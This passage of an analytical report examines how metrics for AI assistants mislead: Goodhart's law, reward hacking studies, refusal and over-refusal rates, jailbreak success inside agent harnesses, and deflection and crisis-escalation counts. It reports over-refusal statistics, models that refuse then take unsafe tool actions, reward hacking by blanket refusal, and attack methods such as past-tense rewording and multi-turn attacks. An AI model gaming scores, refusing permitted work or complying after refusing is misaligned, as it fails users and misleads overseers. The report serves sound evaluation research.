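In this simple version the metric accurately reflects effort, so the model fits the Bristol case better than the altered ambulance records. The worker divides effort only once, which rules out the ratchet effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. The model also assumes a reward for every unit of improvement, while many targets have a cut-off. A team that has safely passed a cut-off may go back to unmeasured work, but a team just short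 of it could neglect that work more than the example predicts.

Total effort can grow in the multitask model, as it does from 4 to 5 in the example. This is one way a target can do net good, as some targets did in England. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI agents instead of staff, but it gives the agent a fixed budget of effort. Evaluators check only some aspects of quality, and the paper proves that the agent puts too little effort into the unchecked aspects and that the result is worse than the ideal. But the paper also assumes that any motivation the agent has apart from the evaluation already matches the designer's priorities. With a fixed budget and priorities that are already correct, evaluation can only make things worse, so the proof cannot show whether a real metric does more good than harm.

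Their argument about tools is more useful for an assistant that pays claims and changes bookings. Each tool can fail alone, and two tools can fail in combination, for instance if the assistant cancels an appointment and then pays a claim for it. Going from five tools to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. If a constant share of pairs can fail this way, a company that adds a fixed number of tests per tool will check a shrinking share of the possible failures.

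### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The multitask model covers only one way a metric can stop serving its purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

**Regressional.** A metric equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Suppose the insurer tries 20 system prompts against 200 attacks each, and every prompt has a true attack success rate of 5%. The best of the 20 will typically let through about five attacks instead of ten, an apparent rate of 2.5%. On new attacks, that prompt's rate will return to about 5%. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with an inexact metric, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to correct. A team can assume from the start that part of an unusually good score is luck.

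In the **extremal** case, the metric tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not outside it. Raising the deflection rate from 40% to 60% might mean the assistant answers more routine questions about opening hours and coverage. To reach 95%, it would also have to keep disputed claims and medical emergencies away from staff. Data from the ordinary range would give little warning of this.

In the **causal** form, someone acts on the metric, or on something linked to it, without affecting the goal. Suppose the insurer counts a contact as resolved if the customer doesn't return within a week, which has usually meant the problem was solved. The security team then adds a login step to the chat, and some customers don't return because they have forgotten their passwords. The resolution rate rises although the assistant has solved no more problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*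 (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because they are more informative, but selecting for length alone gives longer answers that are no better.

In the **adversarial** case, another party with different goals responds to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. If the insurer paid a vendor for each case escalated to its crisis team, the vendor could earn more by escalating customers who were merely annoyed.

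Only the adversarial form requires a second party with different goals. A single honest team can cause any of the other forms by choosing the best score, pushing a metric too far or changing a website. Even adversarial cases don't have to involve deception. The team in the worked example falsified nothing and moved effort only because the reward had changed its priorities.

A falling metric or a disappointed customer is not enough to show which of the four forms is at work. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call the forms "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" and ask for evidence of the mechanism itself. For the 20 prompts, that evidence would come from a retest on new attacks. For the login step, the insurer would need to phone some of the customers who did not return.

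### When does improving a metric stay safe?

If a metric is never more than two points off for any version of the assistant the insurer might choose, the top scorer is at most four points worse than the best version. The gap can reach four because the metric might overrate the top scorer by two and underrate the best version by two. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) extends this idea to errors whose possible size grows as an AI system moves away from its starting behaviour, but notes that finding the limit on a real evaluator's errors is a separate empirical problem.

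The kind of error matters as well as its size. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens to the goal as selection for the metric becomes ever stricter. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving even though the correlation between metric and goal among the selected cases falls to zero. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and an unrelated error has a variance of 1, about 80% of a very high score comes from the goal.

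The result changes when very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows. In the case Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low, and ever stricter selection drives the goal down to its minimum. An assistant's metrics are mostly percentages, which are bounded, so these results apply only loosely. Still, many small grading mistakes are probably less dangerous than one shortcut that earns a perfect score, such as refusing everything in a test of harmful requests.

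*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that a system can improve on the true goal by raising a metric, provided it is penalised enough for departing from its existing behaviour. The proof applies to metrics that correlate with the true goal under that existing behaviour, as average speed does with traffic flow when people drive normally.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a related guarantee. With both the metric and the goal measured in standard deviations,

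true improvement ≥ r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(D − P²)

Here r is the correlation under the old behaviour, P is the gain on the metric, and D measures how much the new mix of situations and actions differs from the old one. If r is 0.8, P is 1 and D is 2, the true improvement is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If D is 5 instead, the bound falls to 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the true outcome could get worse despite the same gain on the metric.

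The guarantee covers only situations and actions that already occurred under the old behaviour, so it would not apply if the insurer let the assistant pay claims for the first time. The insurer would also need to know r, which means checking true outcomes for at least a sample of conversations.

Choosing from a short list of configurations is safer in principle than adjusting behaviour freely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about "unhackable" metrics, for which no change that raises the metric lowers performance on the true goal. If the insurer chooses from a fixed list of configurations, an unhackable metric that isn't equivalent to the goal exists under mild conditions. If the insurer can adjust behaviour continuously, any useful unhackable metric must be equivalent to the goal. The theorems don't show how to find the metric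 without already knowing the goal.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion about restraint. They prove, under idealised conditions, that an extremely capable AI pursuing an imperfect objective produces catastrophic outcomes unless its designers supply more information about what they want than is practical. They also prove that, however little information the designers supply, some imperfect objective improves on the starting point if the AI pursues it only moderately. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that a safe amount of optimisation exists, but not how much is safe for a given metric.

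All these guarantees also depend on how the goal is defined. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines "safety hacking" as producing an unsafe output that passes an automated safety check. Declining to answer doesn't count as a failure, so an assistant that declined every request would have a perfect record.

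## What does the refusal rate miss?

The refusal rate also rewards an assistant that declines every request, as the formulas for the three main test scores show:

refusal rate on harmful requests = harmful requests declined ÷ harmful requests tested

over-refusal rate = harmless requests declined ÷ harmless requests tested

attack success rate = harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer or action ÷ harmful requests tested

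An assistant that refuses everything gets perfect scores on the first metric (100%) and the third (0%). Only its score on the second, also 100%, shows the problem.

In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained parts of a model only on a stock refusal. The resulting model refused almost everything, yet a judge model gave its replies about 5 out of 10 for informativeness. They also argue that a blanket refusal can do harm because it may push a person in distress to look for a way around the safeguards or move to an unmoderated service.

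### Two assistants

Suppose the insurer tests two assistants on 100 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, such as a request for help wording a claim for an accident that never happened.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests declined | 80 | 40 |
| Harmful requests given a harmful answer | 15 | 2 |
| Harmful requests given some other answer | 5 | 58 |
| Harmless requests declined | 20 | 3 |

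A manager who looked only at refusal rates would choose assistant A, which refuses twice as often as assistant B but gives more than seven times as many harmful answers. When asked about a fake accident, B usually explains that a false claim is fraud and describes what the policy does cover. OpenAI has moved its models towards replies of this kind, which it calls safe completions.

Real models can differ in the same way. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rates were 0.8% and 0.16%. Across all 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers was −0.03, practically zero. Most of these models are small and old by current standards, so the results are better evidence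 that the two failures can vary independently than of how often they do in today's products.

### How evaluators count refusals

The simplest way to count refusals is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it misses refusals in unusual words and can wrongly count a reply that apologises and then helps. Alternatively, a second model can read the reply, either a classifier trained to recognise refusals or a general model with written instructions. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that ready-made classifiers are trained on generic data and may not recognise how a particular application refuses. For example, the insurer's assistant might decline a request by sending only a link to the policy terms.

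For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three researchers labelled a model's replies to 450 prompts by hand. Phrase matching agreed with their consensus on 90.0% of replies, and a classifier called WildGuard agreed on 96.3%. If most of phrase matching's mistakes went in the same direction, they could outweigh the difference between two models' refusal rates.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) prefers phrase matching for measuring over-refusal, on the grounds that earlier work had checked it against human labels and its results are easier to reproduce than those of proprietary judge models. In a supporting test, the classifier LlamaGuard-3 usually found less over-refusal than phrase matching did. That test used phrase matching as the baseline, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with human labels. The pattern reversed for a model that had not yet learned to follow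 instructions and rarely used stock refusals. Phrase matching put its over-refusal rate at 0.4%, while the classifier put it at 3.2%.

A judge model's verdict also depends on its instructions. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) tells its judge to count a blank reply as a refusal, while *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a non-refusal. If an assistant crashes and returns a blank reply on 10 of 100 harmful requests, its refusal rate is 10 percentage points higher under the first rule. Gupta and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Opus 5, against Claude Fable 5 and found 97.4% agreement, but two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes.

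Another choice is whether to distinguish refusals by their reasons. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite missing tools. When given harmful tasks, the model Qwen3-8B cited only the harm in 84.1% of cases and mentioned missing tools in another 13.3%, usually along with the harm. An assistant that refuses only because it lacks tools may comply once a company gives it those tools, such as access to a payment system.

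### Why the two rates don't add up to 100%

An assistant can fail to refuse a harmful request and still give a harmless reply. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) give clear examples in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first alone and then inside five scientific "harnesses", the software and instructions that connect a model to tools and guide it through several steps. A phrase-matching program counted refusals, and three judges, all running on GPT-5.5, classified replies as harmful or harmless.

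GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of direct requests and had an attack success rate of 2.7%. Inside a harness called DrugAgent, its refusal rate fell to 8.7%, but its attack success rate also fell, to 1.3%. The table compares these results with others from the study.

| System and type of request | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna alone, direct | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent, direct | 8.7% | 1.3% |
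| GPT-5.2 alone, past tense | 81.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.2 in CACTUS, past tense | 52.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 alone, direct | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, direct | 18.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, adaptive attack | 80% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 in ChemToolAgent, adaptive attack | 6% | 60% |

"Past tense" means the researchers reworded the request with a known trick for avoiding refusals. In the adaptive attack, a program repeatedly rewrote the request based on the model's replies. The first six rows are averages over three runs of the 50 requests, and the last two come from a single search per request.

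The percentages for GPT-6-Luna correspond to 69 refusals and 4 harmful answers in 150 replies, so at least 77 replies were neither. In DrugAgent, there were 13 refusals and 2 harmful answers, so at least 135 were neither. The difference between 4 and 2 harmful answers is too small to show that DrugAgent made the model safer, but the refusal rate fell by more than four-fifths with no sign of a rise in harmful answers.

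Replies in the remaining group might redirect the user, contain chemistry that doesn't work, or break off halfway. The study's totals don't show how many were of each kind. Failed answers are a plausible explanation for the DrugAgent results, since DrugAgent lowered three other models' scores on difficult science questions. But it also lowered GPT-5.2's scores on those questions while raising its attack success rate from 1.3% to 50.0%, so lower ability doesn't guarantee safety. Under the adaptive attack, GPT-6-Luna's attack success rate was also higher in DrugAgent (8%) than alone (2%).

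The general relationship is

refused + harmful − both + neither = 100%

A reply can count as both a refusal and harmful, for instance when an agent declines in words but carries out the action. It can also count as neither. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% therefore gives the attack success rate only if "both" and "neither" are equally common, for instance when each is zero.

The attack success rate also depends on whether evaluators attack with one message or several. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that single-message attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 2.74% of attempts, while attacks over several messages succeeded in 24.68%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 2.19% and 11.16%. Amazon's Nova models, however, resisted attacks better in longer conversations.

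### From XSTest to current over-refusal tests

Over-refusal became a standard measurement largely through XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, many of them similar in form. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama 2 refused on the grounds that it could not help harm any living being, "including a Python process".

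XSTest is now mainly of historical interest. In the same audit, Llama-2-7B refused 9.8% of its safe prompts, but several later models refused none. The test also consists of single questions, so it can't show whether an agent wrongly refuses halfway through a task. OR-Bench is larger and uses harmless requests that sound risky. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the benchmark's judge labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count towards the over-refusal rate.

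The choice of test can reverse how two models rank. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and Teuken-7B refused 4.6%. On XSTest, Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% and Teuken-7B refused 11.1%.

Combining both kinds of error into one score raises another problem. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) weights XSTest errors by the number of prompts of each type:

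wrong rate = (250/450) × share of safe prompts refused + (200/450) × share of unsafe prompts fully answered

An assistant that refuses everything has a wrong rate of 55.6%, and one that answers everything has a wrong rate of 44.4%. The second assistant scores better, even though it helps with every harmful request, only because XSTest has more safe prompts than unsafe ones.

Claude Fable 5 shows how much scores for one product can vary. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI saw it refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that Artificial Analysis saw it hand about 8% of tasks to an older model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* cites Anthropic's early data, in which over 95% of sessions involved no such handover, but adds that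 the filters appear quite sensitive. These figures can all be accurate because they cover different questions and count different events, so an average over all sessions would be a poor guide for a biology teacher.

### When the assistant can act

Refusals are an even weaker guide when an assistant can use tools. Gupta and colleagues wrote versions of the same request, one for chat and others for a model with tools such as a wire transfer or a patient-record search. They checked the tool calls against 20 forbidden actions. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version. The tool versions also named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording. Command R had the lowest rate and called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

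Some unsafe behaviour has nothing to do with refusing. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives the example of two agents that both complete a harmless task, one with access to a single folder and the other with access to the whole account. A test that records only whether they refused gives them the same score.

Newer benchmarks for agents therefore record several outcomes. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones. When agents had to choose their own tools, GPT-5 refused 77.9% of the harmful tasks and 8.3% of the harmless ones, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the harmful tasks and none of the harmless ones. Qwen3-32B refused harmless tasks (19.0%) slightly more often than harmful ones (16.0%). Some models appeared safer on the most complex tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute this to failed planning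 that showed up as refusal, so those models might become more dangerous as their planning improves.

In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) ran longer conversations, averaging 14.7 turns, in which a simulated user could change tactics after each reply. Each conversation ends in one of five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal, or "indeterminate", for cases such as a broken tool. The first two result columns below cover hostile conversations, the next two cover harmless ones, and the last gives the share of initial refusals that later gave way to an unsafe action.

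| Model | Unsafe completion | Correct refusal | Harmless task completed | Over-refusal | Collapse after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 78% | 94% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 69% | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 67% | 72% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 64% | 89% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 26% | 69% | 30% | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 12% | 61% | 33% | 60% |

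GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but had twice the rate of unsafe completions. Opus 4.6 was much less useful than Terra on harmless tasks. Mistral Large 3 did badly on both safety and usefulness, and most of its initial refusals did not last. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have counted those conversations as safe. Judging only the final message would also have missed 22% of the unsafe completions, because the evidence was in the tool calls.

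These scores are preliminary, and some are inconsistent. Asif and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol had unsafe completions in 2% of hostile conversations, but also that it refused and then acted unsafely in 4%. They also report that Llama-3.3-70B completed 97% of harmless tasks and over-refused 10%, although each task can have only one outcome. The large differences between models are more credible than gaps of a few points. All of the models are older than the strongest now available.

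### How two teams can trade one number for the other

Suppose the insurer's security team owns the test of harmful requests and its customer-service team owns the test of harmless ones. Either team can improve its own score by changing the system prompt, but the change can worsen the other team's score.

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), which tests how models handle risky biology requests, adding a general safety instruction to GPT-OSS-120B raised its refusals of harmful requests from 2.7% to 94.3%. It also raised refusals of harmless biology requests from 0.4% to 18.2%. A security team that reported only the first result would appear to have nearly solved the problem.

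The effect on customers depends on how common harmful requests are. If they made up 100 of every 100,000 and these rates carried over, the instruction would stop about 92 more of them and turn away about 17,800 more harmless requests. That might be worthwhile if the 92 were dangerous enough, but neither team's score is enough to decide. If customer service then removed the instruction to improve its own score, the security score would fall sharply. English hospitals similarly shifted a problem when they kept patients waiting in ambulances.

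This trade is avoidable. In the same experiment, a filter trained specifically on such requests blocked 98.9% of the harmful ones and only 1.0% of the harmless ones. Two teams with separate targets have little reason to build a filter like that when a simple instruction immediately improves one team's score. Reporting both numbers as paired metrics would at least make the trade visible. The experiment shows that the trade is possible, but it doesn't show whether teams at AI companies make it.

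### Why keep the refusal rate at all?

Refusals are easier to judge than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models from different developers to label the same replies. Across models and benchmarks, the over-refusal rates measured with the two judges had a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation for harmful answers was only 0.36. One judge labeled 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers harmful, and the other labeled 1.12%. Their labels differed most on replies that gave partial help or began with a warning. Judging harm can also require an expert, in chemistry for example, while most people can recognize a refusal.

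The refusal rate can also reveal a weakness before it causes harm. If an assistant tries to answer harmful requests and fails, its attack success rate will stay low until a more capable model replaces it. Lee and colleagues report refusals partly because technical errors are unlikely to remain a safeguard. When both rates are low, someone should read the replies to find out whether the assistant redirected users safely or tried to comply and made technical errors.

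A sudden change in the refusal rate is also worth investigating. When GPT-5.5's refusal rate under adaptive attack fell from 80% to 6% inside ChemToolAgent, harmful answers increased greatly. But when GPT-5.2's rate fell by 29 points in CACTUS, harmful answers decreased. The refusal rate is what Bevan and Hood call a tin opener. The insurer can use it to decide which conversations to examine, but setting a target for it would reward assistant A.

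## What do deflection rates and escalation counts reward?

The deflection rate rises when a customer's contact with the insurer's assistant never reaches a human agent, and the escalation count rises when the assistant passes a case to one, so the two metrics reward opposite choices. If the insurer pays its customer-service team for deflection and its safety team for escalations, the first will try to raise the assistant's threshold for escalating and the second will try to lower it.

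The two metrics are nearly opposites, but the insurer can record both an escalation and a deflected contact when the assistant shows a customer a crisis helpline number and the chat ends there.

### A thousand contacts

Of 1,000 contacts with the insurer, 800 never reach a human. The assistant solves 500 of these and answers 100 wrongly, and the customer gives up in the other 200. Staff take the remaining 200 contacts and solve 90% of them. The deflection rate is 80%, and the assistant resolves 50% of all contacts.

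The insurer then moves the "speak to a person" button three menus down, and half of the customers who would have reached staff give up. In the last column of the table, the insurer instead makes the button obvious, and 150 of the 200 frustrated customers use it.

| | Original design | Button hidden | Button obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the assistant | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Answered wrongly | 100 | 100 | 100 |
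| Abandoned | 200 | 300 | 50 |
| Passed to staff | 200 | 100 | 350 |
| Solved by staff | 180 | 90 | 315 |
| Deflection rate | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Resolution rate, assistant alone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Resolution rate, assistant and staff | 68% | 59% | 81.5% |

Hiding the button raises the deflection rate by ten points, but the insurer solves 90 fewer problems. The assistant is equally good in all three designs, so its own resolution rate does not change.

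In practice, some of the 500 customers whom the assistant could have helped would also press an obvious button. Their calls would take up staff time and lengthen the queue for everyone else, which is a good reason to deflect some contacts. Someone who wants to know the opening hours is better off with an instant answer.

The resolution rate is only as accurate as the insurer's test for a solved problem. If every chat that ends without a transfer counts as resolved, the assistant's rate is 80%, the same as its deflection rate. If a contact counts as resolved when the customer doesn't return within a week, many of the 100 wrong answers will be counted as successes, because a customer who is wrongly told that a treatment isn't covered may believe it. The rate also depends on the denominator. The assistant solved 62.5% of the 800 contacts it kept, and it could raise that figure to 71% by handing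 the 100 it got wrong to staff. Some vendors now charge for each resolved contact, so these definitions can also affect the bill.

### When is a lost contact a safety matter?

Most failed contacts waste a few minutes of the customer's time. A failure is a safety matter when a later answer can't undo the damage. Money sent to a fraudster gets harder to recover as time passes, and a customer who is delayed can also lose legal protection. Under US rules, someone who reports a lost debit card within two business days of noticing is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised transfers, but a slower report can raise that to $500. A customer with chest pain who asks whether the policy covers an ambulance needs to hear that they should call one. A customer who asks whether life insurance pays out after a suicide may be considering suicide.

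Urgent contacts are too rare to noticeably change an average. If 10 of the 1,000 are urgent and the assistant keeps all 10 away from staff, the deflection rate rises by at most one percentage point.

A rough rule is to bring in a person when the chance that the assistant fails, multiplied by the cost of failure, exceeds the cost of staff time. If a staff contact costs £5, a 2% chance of missing a £3,000 fraud justifies a transfer because the expected loss is £60, while a 2% chance of getting the opening hours wrong doesn't because the expected loss is a few pence. This assumes that staff would get the case right, and nobody can sensibly price a suicide this way. But the rule suggests that the insurer should set separate thresholds for different kinds of contact, which a single deflection target discourages.

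### Complaints about bank chatbots

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees banks and lenders, has collected reports from customers who could not reach a person. Its June 2023 report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, describes "doom loops" in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way out. One customer trying to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due got stuck in a loop with the virtual assistant, and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. Another received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe, and the chatbot kept telling them to log in to an account they didn't have.

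Some chatbots recognised a dispute only if the customer used particular words. This can be a legal problem as well as a nuisance, because a bank has duties once a customer disputes a transaction. The CFPB warned that a chatbot could fail to detect that a customer was invoking their rights.

A deflection metric counts all of these as successes if the customer gives up, and so does a simple calculation of savings. The CFPB cites an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per interaction. At that rate, the 800 deflected contacts in the original design above save $560, of which $210 comes from customers who gave up or got a wrong answer.

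Competition may not correct this. Customers usually find out how hard it is to reach a person only after they have chosen a bank and run into trouble, and they don't choose their mortgage servicer or credit reporting company. The CFPB concluded that the savings could give firms a strong incentive to route people to chatbots even when service gets worse.

Complaints can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. About 98 million people used bank chatbots in 2022, and the CFPB does not estimate what share got stuck. Many of those chatbots followed simple rules or matched keywords. Current language models are much better at recognising a dispute described in ordinary words, but a customer still needs a way to reach someone with the authority to cancel a fee.

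### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

A company's own deflection figure can also mislead it. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its union that it would cut 90 roles. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, the bank planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its inquiry line. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* describes the bot's job as triaging calls.

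The bank claimed that the bot had reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said the bank had failed to provide evidence. Members told the union that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the union's *WIN*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

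In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It told Information Age (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*) that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The 45 workers could stay, move within the bank or take redundancy. The union said management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

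Both sides' claims about call volumes could be true. If demand rises by 5,000 calls a week and a bot handles 2,000 of them, staff have 3,000 more calls than before, but the bot has saved them 2,000. A deflection figure compares the calls staff take now with the calls they would take without the bot. A bank deciding how many people it needs has to know how many calls still reach staff, how long they take and whether the increase will last.

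The evidence points to a mistaken inference rather than gaming. The union relied on its members' reports during a dispute it wanted to win, and the bank's statement gave no call numbers. The accounts are also about staffing and contain little about what happened to callers. Information Age notes that Klarna and IBM, like Commonwealth Bank, rehired people after replacing staff with AI.

### Laws on access to a human

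The CFPB noted that its findings impose no obligations, but European law does impose some. EU Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance. It gives consumers who deal with an online tool such as a chatbot a right to human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026. The EU's general data protection law also lets people ask for a human to intervene when a fully automated decision significantly affects them, which could include the rejection of an insurance claim.

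Spain adopted a broader customer-service law in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. Large companies and suppliers of basic services must let customers speak to a person on request, and they must answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average.

A right to speak to a human stops a company from removing that option altogether, which limits how far it can push its deflection rate. But if customers have to ask for a human, the company can still make asking difficult. Spain's response time also creates a new target. A company could pick up within three minutes and then put the caller on hold, much as English hospitals counted trolleys in hallways as beds. We don't yet know whether companies will do this, because the Spanish law is too new.

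### Why an escalation count can rise

The escalation count is harder to interpret than the deflection rate because neither a rise nor a fall is obviously good. In the earlier example, the insurer's weekly escalations rose from 40 to 60. The table gives three explanations for the rise, each of which produces exactly 60.

| | Customers at risk | Found | Missed | False alarms | Escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
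| Starting point | 60 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| More customers at risk | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Better detection | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Lower threshold | 60 | 33 | 27 | 27 | 60 |

The number of people the assistant misses ranges from 10 to 50, even though the count is the same. If the insurer rewarded its safety team for escalating more, the easiest method would be to lower the threshold. That would find three more people at risk but send staff 17 more false alarms. Rewarding fewer escalations would be worse, because the team could succeed by ignoring people.

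Reading the 60 escalated cases would reveal the lower threshold, since 27 would be false alarms instead of 10. It would not distinguish more danger from better detection, because staff would find 50 real cases and 10 false alarms either way. To tell those two apart, the insurer has to look for missed cases among the conversations the assistant did not escalate. This is slow when missed cases are rare. If there are 50 among 20,000 conversations, a reviewer reading at random will find about one in every 400 conversations.

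### How often is a crisis flag right?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 how rare these conversations are, and the proportion of users differs considerably from the proportion of messages. The last two columns of the table show how often a flag would be correct for a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everything else (its specificity). These rates are illustrative and do not describe OpenAI's system.

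| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | Correct flags, by user | Correct flags, by message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 12% | 4% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 6% | 1% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 12% | 3% |

As in the earlier example, the detector finds 135 of the 150 people per 100,000 who show signs of suicidal planning, but it also flags 1% of everyone else, or about 999 people. Only 135 of its 1,134 flags, or 12%, are right, because people without these signs far outnumber people with them. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease and explains that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

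Scanning single messages makes the problem worse, because the share of messages with a warning sign is even smaller than the share of users. The suicide figure for messages also covers more than the one for users, since it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

For 900 million weekly users, the same detector would produce about 10 million flags a week. A second check that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes would keep about 122 of the 135 real cases and only 10 of the 999 false alarms, so 92% of the remaining flags would be right. But the two checks together would miss 28 or 29 of the 150 people at risk. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since a novelist's dark scene could trigger both checks.

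How accurate a flag needs to be depends on what happens once it is raised. It is probably worth showing a helpline number to seven people who don't need it in order to reach one who does, but it would not be worth sending the police to those seven.

Published estimates are also easy to misread. heise online's *ChatGPT* applied the 0.15% to 800 million weekly users and reported 1.2 million conversations, but the result is 1.2 million users, who may each have several conversations. The article also took OpenAI's claim of 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies to mean that more than 20% of replies were still unsatisfactory. But a 65% fall could take the share of unsatisfactory replies from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

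### Crisis referrals under California's SB 243

California law will require some chatbot operators to report one kind of escalation count. SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates "companion chatbots", which are systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Since 1 January 2026, operators have needed a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports.

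The report contains the number of crisis referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year and a description of its protocols. It must not contain personal information. The law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover the insurer's assistant.

The number of notices is hard to interpret without the number of users and an estimate of how many were at risk. Consider two companion apps, each with a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk. The first uses the detector described above and sends 1,350 notices to people at risk and 9,985 to others. The second catches only 40% of people at risk but wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else, so it sends about 600 correct notices and 1,000 needless ones. The first app would report about seven times as many referrals as the second. A reader might correctly conclude that the first app takes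 better care of its users, or wrongly conclude that they are in greater danger. Real counts would be even harder to interpret, because one user can receive many notices and a notice doesn't show whether anyone called the helpline.

SB 243 sets no target for the number of referrals, but the right to sue under it pushes the count upwards. A person harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator that fails to refer someone at risk is exposed to such a claim, while needless notices carry no comparable penalty. Legislators may have wanted this imbalance, since a helpline notice does little harm. But it also gives operators a reason to send more notices regardless of how many users are in crisis.

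### When should a company tell the police?

A police referral can do much more harm if it is wrong. OpenAI treats danger to others differently from danger to oneself. In September 2025 it said that, for privacy reasons, it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*.

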